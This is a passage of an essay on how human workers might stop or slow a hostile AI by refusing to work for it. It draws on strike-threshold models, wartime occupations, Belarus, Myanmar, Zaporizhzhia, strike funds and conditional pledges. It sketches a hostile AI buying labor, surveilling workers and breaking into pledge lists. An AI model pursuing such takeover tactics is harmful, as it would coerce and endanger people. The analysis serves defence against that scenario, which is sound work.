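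Higher pay has a similar effect. Suppose that as many as 99 percent of the world's workers refuse to work for the AI at the going wage. The remaining 35 million are too few for an AI that needs 50 million, so it stops. If it then doubles its wages, it has to win over only one in 230 of the people who refused to get the missing 15 million. Doubling might not be enough, but it would be surprising if fewer than one in 230 needed the money badly enough to accept.

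The wage also affects how soon a robot becomes worth buying. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers) calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks. If strikes pushed the wage up to $300, it would take about four days. An ordinary employer might therefore respond to strikes by automating sooner. A hostile AI would want to replace its workers in any case, so its timing would probably depend more on how many robots it could build than on wages.

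Automation may reduce the required workforce less than one would expect, though. Lee thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand production. If robots take over 99 percent of the work that 50 million people did, 500,000 people can produce as much as before. But if output then grows a hundredfold, the AI needs 50 million people again. An AI that only wanted to survive a strike could get by with 500,000 by giving up that growth, much as the FAA turned away private planes.

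### What a partial refusal achieves

In practice, a refusal well below *L* − *M* can still slow the AI down without stopping it, if the AI is short of workers. The air traffic strike failed, but it cost the airlines nearly $30 million a day in its second week.

Suppose the hostile AI needs one million years of human work to build the robots that will replace people. It has 500,000 suitable workers and cannot find more, so the job takes two years. If some of them refuse, and output falls in proportion, the rest need longer:

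| Share who refuse | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years |
| 40% | 3.3 years |
| Two-thirds | 6 years |
| 90% | 20 years |

It is doubtful that the AI's output would fall in proportion to the number of workers it lost. The FAA lost two-thirds of its controllers but only about a quarter of its airline traffic. If the AI did equally well at dropping its least useful work, losing two-thirds of its workers would delay it by about eight months instead of four years.

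Workers can delay the AI without reaching any particular number, and this changes the calculation for an individual. One person who stays away for a year removes one of the million years of work, which the other workers make up in about a minute. Suppose that every extra year gives people a 10 percent chance of finding another way to stop the AI. The extra minute then lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.2 in a million. For the slightly altruistic worker described earlier, who gives each stranger a millionth of the weight they give themselves, that is worth about $16,000. If a year of life is worth $250,000, the extra minute for 8 billion people adds another $4,000. The total happens to equal the $20,000 that the year away costs.

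The assumed numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Whatever the right numbers are, the worker no longer has to guess how many others will refuse. Someone who is sure that only 1 percent of colleagues will join has no reason to take part in a strike that needs half of them, but by refusing would still delay the AI by about a minute. This makes refusal less of a coordination problem and more like the situation in the free-riding table, where each refusal did some good whatever the other person did. A selfish worker is still tempted to leave refusing to others, because they would get almost nothing for the $20,000.

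Refusals slow the AI only if it is short of workers. If 12,000 specialists want its 10,000 jobs, the first 2,000 refusals delay nothing, because the AI can still fill every job. Among billions of unskilled workers, a partial refusal would be nearly useless unless the AI was growing so fast that it needed every worker it could get.

A partial walkout also changes who is left. Magnuson found that the controllers who stayed at work in 1981 were in better spirits now that the militants were on the picket line. A non-union controller in Miami said he would work 16 hours a day, seven days a week, to keep the strikers from coming back. If an AI's least willing workers all quit, the smaller workforce that remained might likewise be much less likely to strike again.

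Slow work avoids this, because reluctant workers keep their jobs and leave no vacancies to fill. Controllers had used the method before the strike. According to Butterworth and colleagues, a one-day slowdown at Chicago's O'Hare airport in August 1980 cost the airlines almost $1 million in extra fuel alone. Workers could do the same to a hostile AI as long as it could not tell a slow worker from a difficult job, but deliberate slowness would be harder to hide if the AI watched every movement through cameras on their heads.

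## What workers did under occupiers and dictators

Unlike the air traffic controllers who struck in 1981, some workers have had to decide whether to keep working for a ruler they knew was a mortal enemy. Their choices are the closest evidence there is on how a hostile AI's workers might behave. The questions in each case, apart from whether the ruler fell, are who stopped working first, how fast others followed, what they lost, who replaced them, and why the refusal lasted or ended.

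### Working for the occupier in Belgium and France

Most people in occupied western Europe kept working. Germany invaded Belgium on May 10, 1940, and five days later Alexandre Galopin was already saying that it would be necessary to keep things running, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*. Galopin led the Société Générale, a holding company with nearly half of Belgium's iron and steel production and at least a quarter of its coal mines. He and the country's other leading bankers and industrialists formed a committee with no legal authority. Under their policy, which became known as the Galopin doctrine, firms would produce for Germany but refuse to make arms and ammunition. In return, the committee hoped that Germany would send food and not repeat its 1916 deportations of Belgian workers.

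According to Gillingham's *The Baron de Launoit* (1974), Belgian industry made goods worth about 65 billion francs for German buyers during the occupation, more than the Belgian state spent in that time. Gillingham rejected the two justifications for this, that it brought in food and that it protected workers from deportation. Hardly any food came from Germany, and Belgians lived on what they grew. The German officials who placed the orders could not promise to spare workers from deportation, because other officials controlled labor policy. If production had protected workers, fewer should have gone to Germany as output rose, but both rose together until the end of 1943.

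That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Germany's growing needs pushed up both numbers. We can't tell from their parallel rise how many more people Germany would have taken from idle factories. Other historians have been kinder to the committee. Luyten (2019) reports that Etienne Verhoeyen thought Gillingham had drawn hasty conclusions from limited material, and that Verhoeyen described the industrialists' policy as the lesser evil, somewhere between collaboration and resistance.

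Force alone does not explain the output either. The German military government in Belgium never had more than a thousand officials in a country of about eight million people, so it depended on Belgians to run the economy. Gillingham pointed out that production for Germany kept rising as the prospect of a German victory faded, growing by about 17 percent between 1941 and 1943.

France was similar on a larger scale. Fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers administered the country until 1943, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008). *Working for the enemy* reports that French aircraft companies, both state-owned and private, delivered everything they made to Germany, a total of 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines. *Collaboration in wartime France 1940–1944* (Lemmes, 2008) found that most French firms accommodated themselves to the occupation, and that enthusiastic collaboration and real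 resistance were both rare.

The Germans paid for these goods, but with French money. In 1940 they charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it cost, and spent the surplus on French products. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*, put the payments at 37 percent of French GDP in 1941 and 55 percent in 1943, although the GDP figures leave out a large black market. A hostile AI that controlled a government could likewise tax people who refused to work for it and use the money to pay those who didn't refuse.

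Some workers went further than staying in their old jobs and volunteered to work in Germany. Almost 250,000 French people did so between 1940 and 1942, usually for short stays, according to Spina's *Working in the Enemy's Country*. More than 600,000 others went later under compulsion. The German Bundesarchiv counts about 189,000 Belgian volunteers, half of the Belgians who worked in Germany during the war. Some of these volunteers had few alternatives, since the defeat had left many Belgians without jobs. Gillingham notes that wages were also higher in Germany.

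Historians know much more about why managers carried on than about why workers did, because managers wrote notes to one another and had to defend themselves after the war. Most workers had a simpler choice once the factories reopened, because refusing to work meant no wage in a country short of food. Luyten found that the occupation's new rules let employers hold down wages, so workers may also have borne part of the cost of their employers' policy, the Galopin doctrine.

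Employers protected one another by following a common policy. Verhoeyen thought this was partly a precaution for after the war, because it would be hard to prosecute everybody. The precaution largely worked. Belgian prosecutors did give economic collaboration priority, and Luyten's *The Belgian Economic Elite and the Punishment of Economic Collaboration* describes how they rejected the committee's right to set the rules. But they mostly punished employers who had stepped outside what their industry had agreed on, or whose business had expanded sharply. Granovetter's safety in numbers can therefore also protect people who keep working. If half a town works for a hostile AI, the other half will find it harder to treat them all as traitors.

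On May 10, 1941, the anniversary of the German invasion of Belgium, workers walked out of the Cockerill steelworks in Seraing, near Liège, led by the Communist Julien Lahaut. The strike spread through the region's heavy industry to about 70,000 people and lasted eight days. It was partly an act of defiance, but the workers demanded higher wages. The Germans arrested about 400 people and ended the strike by granting a raise, after which the strikers went back to producing for them.

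If a million Belgians had worked in industry for 25 days a month over the 52 months of occupation, they would have worked 1.3 billion days in total. The strike took away at most 560,000 of those days, or only about one in 2,300.

### The Netherlands in 1943

Dutch workers at first had good material reasons to keep working. *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* found that industrial production did not fall until after the end of 1941, and that the first year and a half of occupation was the best period in a decade. But in February 1941, after the Germans had rounded up more than 400 Jews, 300,000 people in and around Amsterdam joined a strike organized by the outlawed Communist Party. The Germans ended it with violence after two days.

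The next large strike was unplanned. On April 29, 1943, the Germans announced that about 300,000 former Dutch soldiers had to report for work in Germany. Workers at the Stork engineering works in Hengelo, in the eastern Netherlands, walked out the same day. Their leader, Jan Berend Vlam, had just spent eight months in a prison camp. A telephone operator at the works rang other companies with the news. By the next day the strike had reached much of the country, including mines in the south, and farmers were refusing to deliver milk. Some estimates put the number of strikers as high as half a million.

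The Germans imposed summary justice, under which they could shoot a striker hours after arresting him. They executed about 80 people and announced the executions. Their patrols shot dead roughly 95 more people in the streets and injured hundreds. Most strikers were back at work within a week, so the Germans never had to replace them.

It spread so quickly partly because the announcement had reached everyone at once. Almost every workplace had former soldiers in it, so their colleagues could see who was affected and knew that others could too. The announcement also concerned something that would happen to particular people within weeks. A worker whose brother is about to be deported has more reason to act than one thinking about the outcome of the war. An employer that worsened its terms for a few people at a time, as Egypt's governments did with bread, would not give all its workers a reason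 to act at the same moment.

The strike did not make the Germans withdraw the order, but most of the former soldiers never reported. Many went into hiding, which a person can do without waiting for anyone else to refuse, though it requires food, ration cards and a household willing to take the risk. By the autumn of 1944, between 60,000 and 200,000 people were hiding over 300,000 others from the Germans, including Jews, resistance members and men avoiding labor service. About a million people knew about those in hiding and said nothing.

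### A strike with wages

The Dutch railways kept running through the strikes of 1943, and their trains carried more than 100,000 Jews towards the camps. On September 17, 1944, about 30,000 railway workers stopped work, and most stayed out until the liberation in May 1945.

The Dutch government in exile in London ordered the railway strike over its radio station on the day Allied parachutists landed near Arnhem. Every railway worker who heard the broadcast could assume that the others had heard it or soon would, so nobody had to be the first to refuse. Joining also seemed to carry little risk, because the workers expected the Allies to arrive within days. But the landings failed to open the way into the north, and the strikers spent the winter in hiding.

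The strikers could stay there because a secret fund was paying them. Walraven van Hall, the banker who ran it, had begun by raising money for the families of Dutch sailors stranded abroad. By 1944 the fund also supported people in hiding and resistance groups. It borrowed from banks and wealthy people, whom the exiled government promised to repay after the war. Van Hall and his helpers also swapped forged treasury bills for real ones at the central bank and cashed the real ones for about 50 million guilders. Couriers brought the strikers their pay. The Germans arrested van Hall in January 1945 and shot him on February 12, but the payments went on.

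In the threshold formula, the fund removed most of the difference between the wage for working and the income from refusing. Strikers still faced arrest, but they no longer had to be so opposed to helping the enemy that they would starve rather than do it. The fund was also what Olson called a selective incentive, because only strikers received the money.

The fund worked for other reasons too. The government had promised to honor the debt, and people believed it would soon be back in power. Anyone who kept driving trains for the Germans would have had to explain it to that government. The fund also supported only about 30,000 railway workers in a country of nine million.

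The Germans brought in several thousand of their own railway staff and ran the trains their army most needed. They also responded to the strike by banning food shipments to the cities in the west. They lifted the ban after some weeks, but food and fuel remained very short. About 22,000 people died in the famine that winter. The embargo, the fighting, frozen canals and the lack of trains all contributed. Most of the people who suffered worst from the strike were therefore not strikers.

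Workers who stopped running power stations for a hostile AI might also cut off electricity to hospitals. If the AI could cut off food or power in return, it could turn neighbors against the strikers without having to find the strikers itself.

### Belarus in 2020

On August 9, 2020, Belarus held a presidential election. The authorities announced that Alexander Lukashenko, in power since 1994, had won about 80 percent of the vote. Police arrested thousands of protesters over the next few days and beat many of them. The government had largely cut off the internet. It came back on August 12, and people released from custody began to show their injuries.

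The first large strike began the next day at BelAZ, a maker of giant mining trucks in the town of Zhodzina. Within a few days, workers had also gone on strike or held protest meetings at the Minsk tractor and wheeled-vehicle plants, a fertilizer factory in Grodno, a steelworks in Zhlobin, and Belaruskali, which mines about a fifth of the world's potash. On August 17 Lukashenko flew to the wheeled-vehicle plant to speak to its workers, whom he had long treated as his natural supporters. They shouted "Leave!" at him, and television carried the scene around the country.

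Belaruskali seemed like a workplace where a refusal would have the most force. It had 16,000 employees and revenue of 4.8 billion Belarusian rubles in 2019, so a complete stoppage would have cost it about 13 million rubles a day, or roughly $6 million. Its miners have rare skills and know one another. But output dropped only briefly. Managers threatened miners with dismissal, and police arrested members of the strike committee. The strike had mostly ended by September, when one miner drew attention to it by handcuffing himself to equipment underground.

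The government used the same methods elsewhere. Sergei Dylevsky, a steel temperer who led the strike committee at the tractor plant, joined the leadership of the opposition's Coordination Council, and police arrested him on August 24. The steelworks dismissed several people who tried to organize a strike. Most Belarusian employees have fixed-term contracts, so a manager can also decline to renew a contract without giving a reason. When staff at state television walked out, Lukashenko brought in journalists from Russia. Within about two weeks of the first strike, nearly all the large factories were working normally again.

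A solidarity fund set up abroad collected several million dollars for people who had lost their jobs, but it came after most workers had decided whether to stop working. The state later froze bank accounts that had received such help. The independent unions, which might have organized support beforehand, had about 15,000 members in the whole country.

On October 13 the opposition leader, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who had fled to Lithuania, tried to restart the strikes by setting a deadline. She gave Lukashenko until October 25 to resign and called a general strike for October 26. Students, pensioners and many small private businesses took part. Some workers at the Grodno factory and a few other plants tried to strike, and police detained people at the gates, but the big state factories kept running. Lukashenko told managers to dismiss strikers and universities to expel students who took part.

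A publicly announced date was enough to bring out the Dutch railway workers but not the workers of Belarus. One reason is that the Belarusian authorities had thirteen days to prepare. Another is that the people most likely to walk out first had already done so in August, and many were now in exile, in jail or looking for work. In Granovetter's terms, the factories had lost their workers with low thresholds, and everyone who remained had seen what happened to those who refused. A failed attack in a global-games model has a similar effect. By surviving August, the regime had shown that it was not among the weakest.

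Most factory workers may also not have wanted a general strike. Opposition to Lukashenko was strongest in Minsk and among younger people. A worker could believe the election was fraudulent and still fear that a strike would ruin the factory that supported the town.

### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021. Doctors and nurses at state hospitals walked out two days later, and teachers, railway staff, civil servants and other public employees followed within the week. People called the walkouts the Civil Disobedience Movement. A bank employee, Ko Bo Bo, founded the Myanmar Bankers Union on February 3, and by February 8 a strike coordinated through Facebook had shut the central bank and most private banks. The union had between 500 and 1,000 members, but it estimated that more than 6,000 bank workers had formally joined the movement and that others had stayed away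 from work without doing so.

The bankers aimed to cut off the army's money by stopping the flow of cash. A small group could do this because every salary and supplier payment passed through them. The junta's deputy governor of the central bank warned of lasting economic damage. For weeks customers queued at cash machines, and businesses struggled to pay their staff.

Estimates of the movement's size are uncertain. A common figure for its peak is about 400,000 people, out of roughly a million on the state's payroll. The numbers come mostly from the movement's supporters, who had reason to overcount, and it is often unclear whether they include people who stayed away for a week or for a year. The figure for teachers is better than most. By May 2021 the junta had suspended about 125,000 of some 430,000 teachers, according to a teachers' federation. That would mean nearly three in ten were still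 refusing to work more than three months after the coup, or at least that the junta classed them as refusing.

Penalties for striking were heavy. Soldiers and police drove striking railway workers and their families out of staff housing in Yangon. The junta charged doctors with incitement, published lists of wanted people and stopped some from leaving the country. It also killed hundreds of protesters in the first few months. Soldiers killed far more people than the Germans had in the Netherlands in 1943, yet the strike lasted much longer than the Dutch one.

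Part of the explanation is that many strikers had other ways to earn. A doctor could see patients at a private or charity clinic, while a railway signalman had no other railway to work for. The lost pay in the threshold formula, *w* − *o*, was therefore smaller for the doctor. The doctor could also claim to be caring for the sick while refusing to work for the army, at least until the junta began arresting doctors for treating people outside the state hospitals. Even so, the loss of hospital staff made the July wave of Covid-19 deadlier.

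Supporters at home and abroad sent donations, and the parallel government formed by ousted legislators ran an online lottery that gave most of its income to strikers. This was not enough. Giving $50 a month to 400,000 people would have cost $240 million a year, and the donors had no central bank to borrow or steal from. The Dutch fund had to support only one-thirteenth as many strikers.

Strikers went back to work gradually. Private banks reopened branches over the spring and summer, after the authorities pressed their owners and the banks threatened to dismiss absentees. The army ran some hospitals with its own doctors, and the education ministry hired new teachers. But tens of thousands of strikers never returned. Some left for areas the resistance controlled, some went abroad, and some joined the armed groups that have fought the army since then.

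### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on March 4, 2022. About 11,000 people worked there, and most of them lived in the neighboring town of Enerhodar. A strike was hardly possible, because even a shut-down reactor needs people to keep its fuel cool. The staff kept running the plant with soldiers on the site, and Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that employed them, kept paying their wages.

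In October 2022, after declaring the region annexed, Russia created a company to run the plant and told the staff to sign new contracts. The consequences of refusing varied. Russian forces detained and expelled the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, and interrogated or beat other employees. Guards took away the site passes of some who would not sign. Yuriy Chernichuk, the chief engineer, signed the Russian contract and became director. He was one of the few people on the site whose help was worth a lot to Russia, and Tullock expected rulers to find both their most valuable allies and their most dangerous enemies among such people.

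Energoatom kept paying people who did not sign, as the Dutch fund had paid the railway workers. But at the start of 2023 Russia made the ruble the only legal currency in the occupied area, so Ukrainian wages became much harder to spend there. Many of those who refused left for Ukrainian-held territory. On February 1, 2024, the plant barred anyone still on Energoatom's payroll. The Russian operator told International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors that it had 4,500 employees and was considering 940 applications. By that count, it had about two-fifths of the earlier workforce under contract.

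Russia could run the plant with so few workers because all six reactors have been shut down since September 2022 and supply no electricity to the grid. Russia has also sent in specialists from its own nuclear plants. The inspectors repeatedly warned about the shortage of experienced staff and its effect on maintenance. An occupier therefore needed far fewer workers to hold the site than it would have needed to generate the plant's 5,700 megawatts.

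A hostile AI would want the electricity, so it would need many more operators. But it could use the danger of an accident in the same way, to keep people at work who would otherwise have left. Operators who think that a reactor will overheat without them have a moral reason to stay, and the AI does not have to offer them anything in return.

### How the theories fare

The strikes that began without an order spread much as a threshold model would predict. They started at one or two workplaces in Hengelo and Zhodzina and at a few hospitals, and each covered much of its country within days. All of them followed a shock that everybody knew about rather than a slow rise in discontent, which fits Kuran's view that discontent can prepare an upheaval but cannot start one by itself.

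Threshold models explain the endings of strikes less well. In Granovetter's version, people who have joined don't leave, but strikers run out of money, and the thresholds that brought people out quickly can then bring them back quickly too. Suppose a fifth of those still out have to go back each week. After three weeks 51 percent of the original strikers are still out, and after four weeks 41 percent. If many of the rest would stay out only as long as at least half of the original strikers did, the strike would collapse in the fourth week, although they could afford to continue.

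| Refusal | Rough size | How long most stayed out | Income while out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam area, February 1941 | 300,000 | 2 days | Little or none |
| Belgium, May 1941 | 70,000 | 8 days | Little or none |
| Netherlands, April–May 1943 | up to 500,000 | less than a week | Little or none |
| Dutch railways, 1944–45 | 30,000 | nearly 8 months | Regular pay from the secret fund |
| Belarusian factories, August 2020 | thousands | up to about two weeks | Some donations, mostly late |
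| Myanmar state employees, from 2021 | perhaps 400,000 | months, and for some years | Donations, savings and private work |

Refusals lasted longest where the strikers had some income, and their length had little to do with how many people joined. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of income from other differences, such as the Dutch expectation of liberation or the railway workers' ability to hide. In the two longest refusals, there was also a rival government that strikers regarded as legitimate.

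The clearest case of workers hiding their views is Belarus, where a president who had relied on the loyalty of factory workers learned on live television that many of them wanted him gone. This habit also helps explain why open dissent in the factories then faded so fast, because people used to hiding their views can hide them again. At Zaporizhzhia, a signed contract does not show whether the signer wanted to work for Russia. Some probably did, and some were probably waiting for Ukraine to return.

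Free riding explains much of the ordinary behavior. Olson would have predicted that workers in Belgium and France would keep producing for four years, because none of them could individually change the outcome of the war. The Belgian strike of 1941 was over wages, and the Dutch strike of 1943 began with a threat to particular men. But free riding does not explain why half a million people risked execution for other people's sons and brothers, or why nearly three in ten of Myanmar's teachers gave up their salaries to defy an army. Kuran's view that people suffer when they act against their convictions, or Fischbacher's finding that some people cooperate if others do, explains their behavior better.

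### Strikes that never began

Historians rarely write about a factory where a few people considered walking out in 1942 and decided against it. A list of famous strikes therefore exaggerates how often workers refuse, and comparing these strikes cannot show what separates a workforce that strikes from one that never does. If ten countries had the same conditions as Myanmar and only one produced a movement, that one case would tell us very little about the effect of those conditions.

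Historians of occupied Belgium and France studied the whole economy, not only its strikes, and found that people usually kept working. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, compared several twentieth-century occupations and concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit a conquered industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling its people to cooperate. He also thought that industrial countries were easier to exploit than poorer ones because they gave the occupier more means of control. People who depend on wages, electricity and shops are easier to pressure than farmers who can eat what they grow. Thompson's humans could protect themselves from an AI by producing only for subsistence, but few people in a modern city could do that for a week.

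The missing records also hide refusals. A machinist who works slowly, loses a part or calls in sick leaves little trace, especially if he does it well. Archives also omit most of the people who turned down a job with the occupier and took a worse one. The visible strikes were rare and dramatic, so they probably aren't a fair measure of how many people refused in some way or of what most people did.

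### Where a hostile AI would differ

Belgian industrialists could call their policy a lesser evil because they expected Belgium to exist after the war, whoever won. Most workers in these cases could also expect to survive if they cooperated, but Jews in the occupied countries could not, and the lesser evil that others accepted did nothing to save them. If an AI's victory would kill everyone, nobody could hope to survive by being useful to it.

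That difference would matter far less to an individual worker than to a body that decides for many people, because the harm would be about the same whether or not any one person worked. Galopin's committee set policy for whole industries, so it had to weigh what would happen to the country. A similar committee facing an AI that meant to kill its members' workers, customers and children could hardly conclude that production was the lesser evil, unless it believed the AI might be persuaded to spare them.

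Occupiers and dictators also offered things people needed, such as rations, police, hospitals and an end to the fighting. An AI could offer the same, and perhaps better medicine and higher wages, for as long as it needed workers. Its position would be weaker if human governments still controlled the police and the money supply. A legitimate government at home could then pay strikers, and people who worked for the AI would be breaking that government's laws.

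Every ruler in these cases could bring in loyal people from somewhere else. German railway crews, Russian journalists and Russian nuclear engineers replaced workers who refused, and soldiers who did not share the workers' loyalties carried out the reprisals. An AI without enough robots would have to hire its replacement workers, guards and informers from among the people it threatened, and each of them could refuse too. Once it had robots to do these jobs, no one could persuade them to switch sides.

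Waiting would also be worse for workers under a hostile AI than it was for workers under occupation. People under occupation could do a little less each year and wait for somebody to free them. The Galopin committee reconsidered its policy in 1941 and 1942, as the war began to turn, and the Dutch railway workers held out through the winter because they expected the Allies to arrive. Nobody outside would come to free people from a hostile AI, and each year of waiting would bring it closer to not needing them.

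## Strike pay, conditional pledges and the record of AI company staff

Dutch railway workers could stay on strike through the winter of 1944 because a secret fund replaced their wages. People who wanted to stop a hostile AI could likewise pay its workers to refuse to work for it. They could also find those workers other jobs, make staying worse for them, or arrange things so that nobody had to refuse first.

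### Paying people to refuse

Suppose the AI has kept the 100 workers whose thresholds ran from 0 to 99 from walking out by giving each a raise of $1,000 a year. If a fund promises $1,000 a year to anyone who refuses to work, refusing costs a worker no more than it did before the raise. Every threshold returns to its old level, and all 100 eventually walk out. The fund then pays $100,000 a year, as much as the AI spent on the raise. But the AI can offer more to anyone who comes back, and the fund has to keep matching it.

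Most strike funds are small compared with the wages they replace. When the United Auto Workers struck the three big Detroit carmakers in September 2023, the union had about $825 million in its strike fund and paid strikers $500 a week. Calling out all roughly 146,000 members at those companies would have cost $73 million a week and emptied the fund in about 11 weeks. The union began with about 13,000 workers at three plants and added others over the following weeks.

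A fund is therefore most useful where a few refusals are enough. Of the 12,000 specialists in the earlier example, 2,001 would have to refuse, and paying each $100,000 a year would cost about $200 million. Paying even $1,000 a year to the 3.45 billion people who would have to turn down unskilled work would cost $3.45 trillion.

The fund's money has to be somewhere the AI can't freeze it, steal it or make it worthless. The fund has to know who is really refusing to work, because someone could draw strike pay while secretly working. Unions usually deal with this by requiring strikers to turn up for picket duty, which also shows the strikers how many of them there are. That would work at a mine, but a person who steers robots from home could picket by day and work at night. The fund would also have to limit payments to people who already worked for the AI when the fund announced the payments,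 or others might take jobs with the AI just to quit and collect strike pay.

Finding a worker another job can cost much less than strike pay, because the new employer gets some work in return for the wages. A chip engineer would probably have several offers, but a miner in a valley with one mine might have none. If a whole industry refused at once, thousands of people would be looking for work in the same week.

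### Making it costly to stay

A fine on people who keep working lowers their thresholds just as strike pay does, and it raises money. If inspectors catch one worker in 20, a fine of $20,000 has about the same effect as $1,000 of strike pay. But only a government, or a union with real power over its members, could collect it.

Neighbors can shame people without any government, but shame has less effect on people who have already been shamed. Once everybody knows that a woman worked for the AI, they may despise her about as much whether she quits tomorrow or stays another year. Their contempt then no longer affects her decision, just as fear of the AI's victory did not affect the wage. An amnesty for everyone who leaves by a certain date would give her a reason to quit. Organizers could not offer one often, because people who expect another amnesty will wait for it.

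### Promising to refuse if enough others do

A conditional pledge instead removes the risk of refusing alone, without changing the wage. Economists have mostly studied the version with money, called an assurance contract. People promise to contribute to something that would benefit them all, and if the promises don't cover its cost, everyone gets their money back. In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed a game of this kind and found that if everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, sensible players will fund it whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs.

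In a version with labor, 100 people are building a robot factory for the AI. If 60 of them refuse to work, the AI can't finish it on time, though it will keep paying the others. The delay would be worth $50,000 to each worker, and refusing would cost a worker $20,000. Someone writes a pledge to refuse that takes effect only if at least 60 people sign.

| How many of the other 99 sign | Result of signing | Result of not signing |
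|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | nothing | nothing |
| Exactly 59 | $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000 | nothing |
| 60 or more | $30,000 | $50,000 |

The pledge solves the coordination problem because nobody who signs can lose their pay without causing the delay. It does not solve free riding, because once 60 others have signed, the delay will happen anyway, and a worker who doesn't sign keeps the $20,000. The temptation would be weaker if 60 refusals closed the whole site, since those who hadn't signed would lose their wages too.

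The pledge can also fail because a worker who expects only a handful of others to sign has nothing to gain by signing. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying signers if the pledge falls short. A $100 bonus makes signing better than not signing in the top row of the table, so everyone ignoring the pledge is no longer a stable outcome.

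If the pledge needed all 100 signatures, the bottom row would disappear, and signing would be the better choice whatever the others did. Economists call such a choice dominant, which explains Tabarrok's title. But one stubborn or bribed worker could then defeat the pledge. A lower target is harder to sabotage, but it makes free riding more attractive, so the bonus has to be larger. The next table gives the smallest bonus that would persuade a self-interested worker who thinks every number of other signers, from 0 to 99, is equally likely.

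| Signatures needed | Bonus needed | Workers the AI must win over to defeat the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about $13,100 | 41 |
| 90 | about $1,900 | 11 |
| 95 | about $750 | 6 |
| 100 | none | 1 |

If 59 people signed a pledge that needed 60, the bonuses would cost about $770,000. Strike pay of $20,000 for 60 people would cost $1.2 million but would also remove the free riding, so the bonus is not obviously the better use of a donor's money. The bonus might also attract people who expect the pledge to fail and sign only to collect it.

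### How well pledges have worked

In laboratory experiments, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021), in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, found that the bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by half or more. Paying them only to early contributors worked as well as paying everyone.

The crowdfunding site Kickstarter has used simple conditional pledges for years. It charges backers only if a project reaches its target, and about four in ten projects succeed. The site can charge backers' cards automatically, but nobody can automatically enforce a pledge to refuse work.

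There is less evidence about pledges to refuse something. In 2005 the British campaign group NO2ID asked people to promise not to register for a national identity card, on condition that 10,000 others did the same. More than 11,000 signed within months. A new government scrapped the cards before registration became compulsory, so nobody found out how many would have kept their word. In 2011 a campaign linked to Occupy Wall Street asked Americans to stop repaying their student loans once a million people had promised to. Only a few thousand signed.

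One pledge whose condition was met had a more discouraging result. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which came in February 2016. By early 2022 only about 6,200 people had moved. If workers were no more reliable, an organizer who needed 60 refusals from a workforce of 100 would have to collect more than 190 signatures, which is impossible. Workers might do better, since colleagues could see on the first morning who had come in. Moving to another state is also more disruptive than leaving some jobs, though a miner who quit might have to move too.

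Each signer could put down a deposit and lose it if the pledge took effect and they went to work anyway. Courts might also treat the pledge like a non-compete clause, which is a promise not to work for a particular employer, though some places refuse to enforce those clauses. Both methods require someone to check who is working.

Someone also has to verify the signatures. If the AI faked 20 of the 60 signatures a pledge needed, the pledge's keeper would announce that it had succeeded, but only 40 people would walk out and the factory would still open on time. Those 40 would lose their jobs by relying on a pledge meant to protect them from that.

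### Keeping the names secret

A list of people who have promised to refuse puts them at risk until enough others have joined. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a general solution in which people give sensitive statements to a trusted third party, who passes them on only if a stated condition is met. Their main example was sexual harassment, where a victim may be willing to accuse someone only if another victim has done so too.

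Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a system for students. A student enters the name of an attacker, and nothing happens unless somebody else enters the same name. Callisto reported that about 15 percent of those who entered a name had found a match. The others had at least revealed themselves only to the system's keeper.

Similarly, an American union that has signed cards from 30 percent of a workforce can ask the National Labor Relations Board for an election, and the board checks the cards without showing them to the employer. Workers at a hostile AI's plant could give a keeper signed pledges to stop work on the first Monday after 600 of them have signed. When the 600th pledge arrives, the keeper sends every signer the full list of names, so that each knows who is willing and knows that the others know. If the 600th never arrives, no strike has failed in public, and the organizers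 can try again.

The weak point of a conditional pledge scheme is whoever keeps the list of pledges. A hostile AI that broke into the list would learn which workers to pay more, move or dismiss. Organizers could use encryption to divide the list among five keepers so that any three could open it. If the AI had an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each keeper, it would have about a 0.9 percent chance of corrupting at least three. The chances would not really be independent, because an AI that found a flaw in software all five used could get every piece at once, so paper cards in five locked drawers might be safer.

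### Staff who objected to military work

Workers at AI companies have several times had to decide whether to continue work they considered wrong or dangerous. Their employers were companies run by people, not AIs known to be hostile, and the disputes concerned military contracts, management or the risks of future systems. But many of these workers have scarce skills, savings and friends at rival firms, so refusing should be easier for them than for almost anyone else.

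In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. According to Wilkins in *Google Has a Major Problem With ICE*, more than 3,100 employees signed a letter against it. They did not promise to stop work. About a dozen people resigned. On June 1, about two months after the letter became public, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

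Around the same time, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. They actually withheld their labor, and their group was small enough for members to watch one another. The Maven contract was also minor for Google, so it was cheap to give up, and Palantir later took on much of the work.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* quotes the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."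 The signers tried to counter that strategy by creating common knowledge, but they only asked their leaders to stand together and did not threaten to do anything themselves. Google announced a classified Pentagon contract in April.

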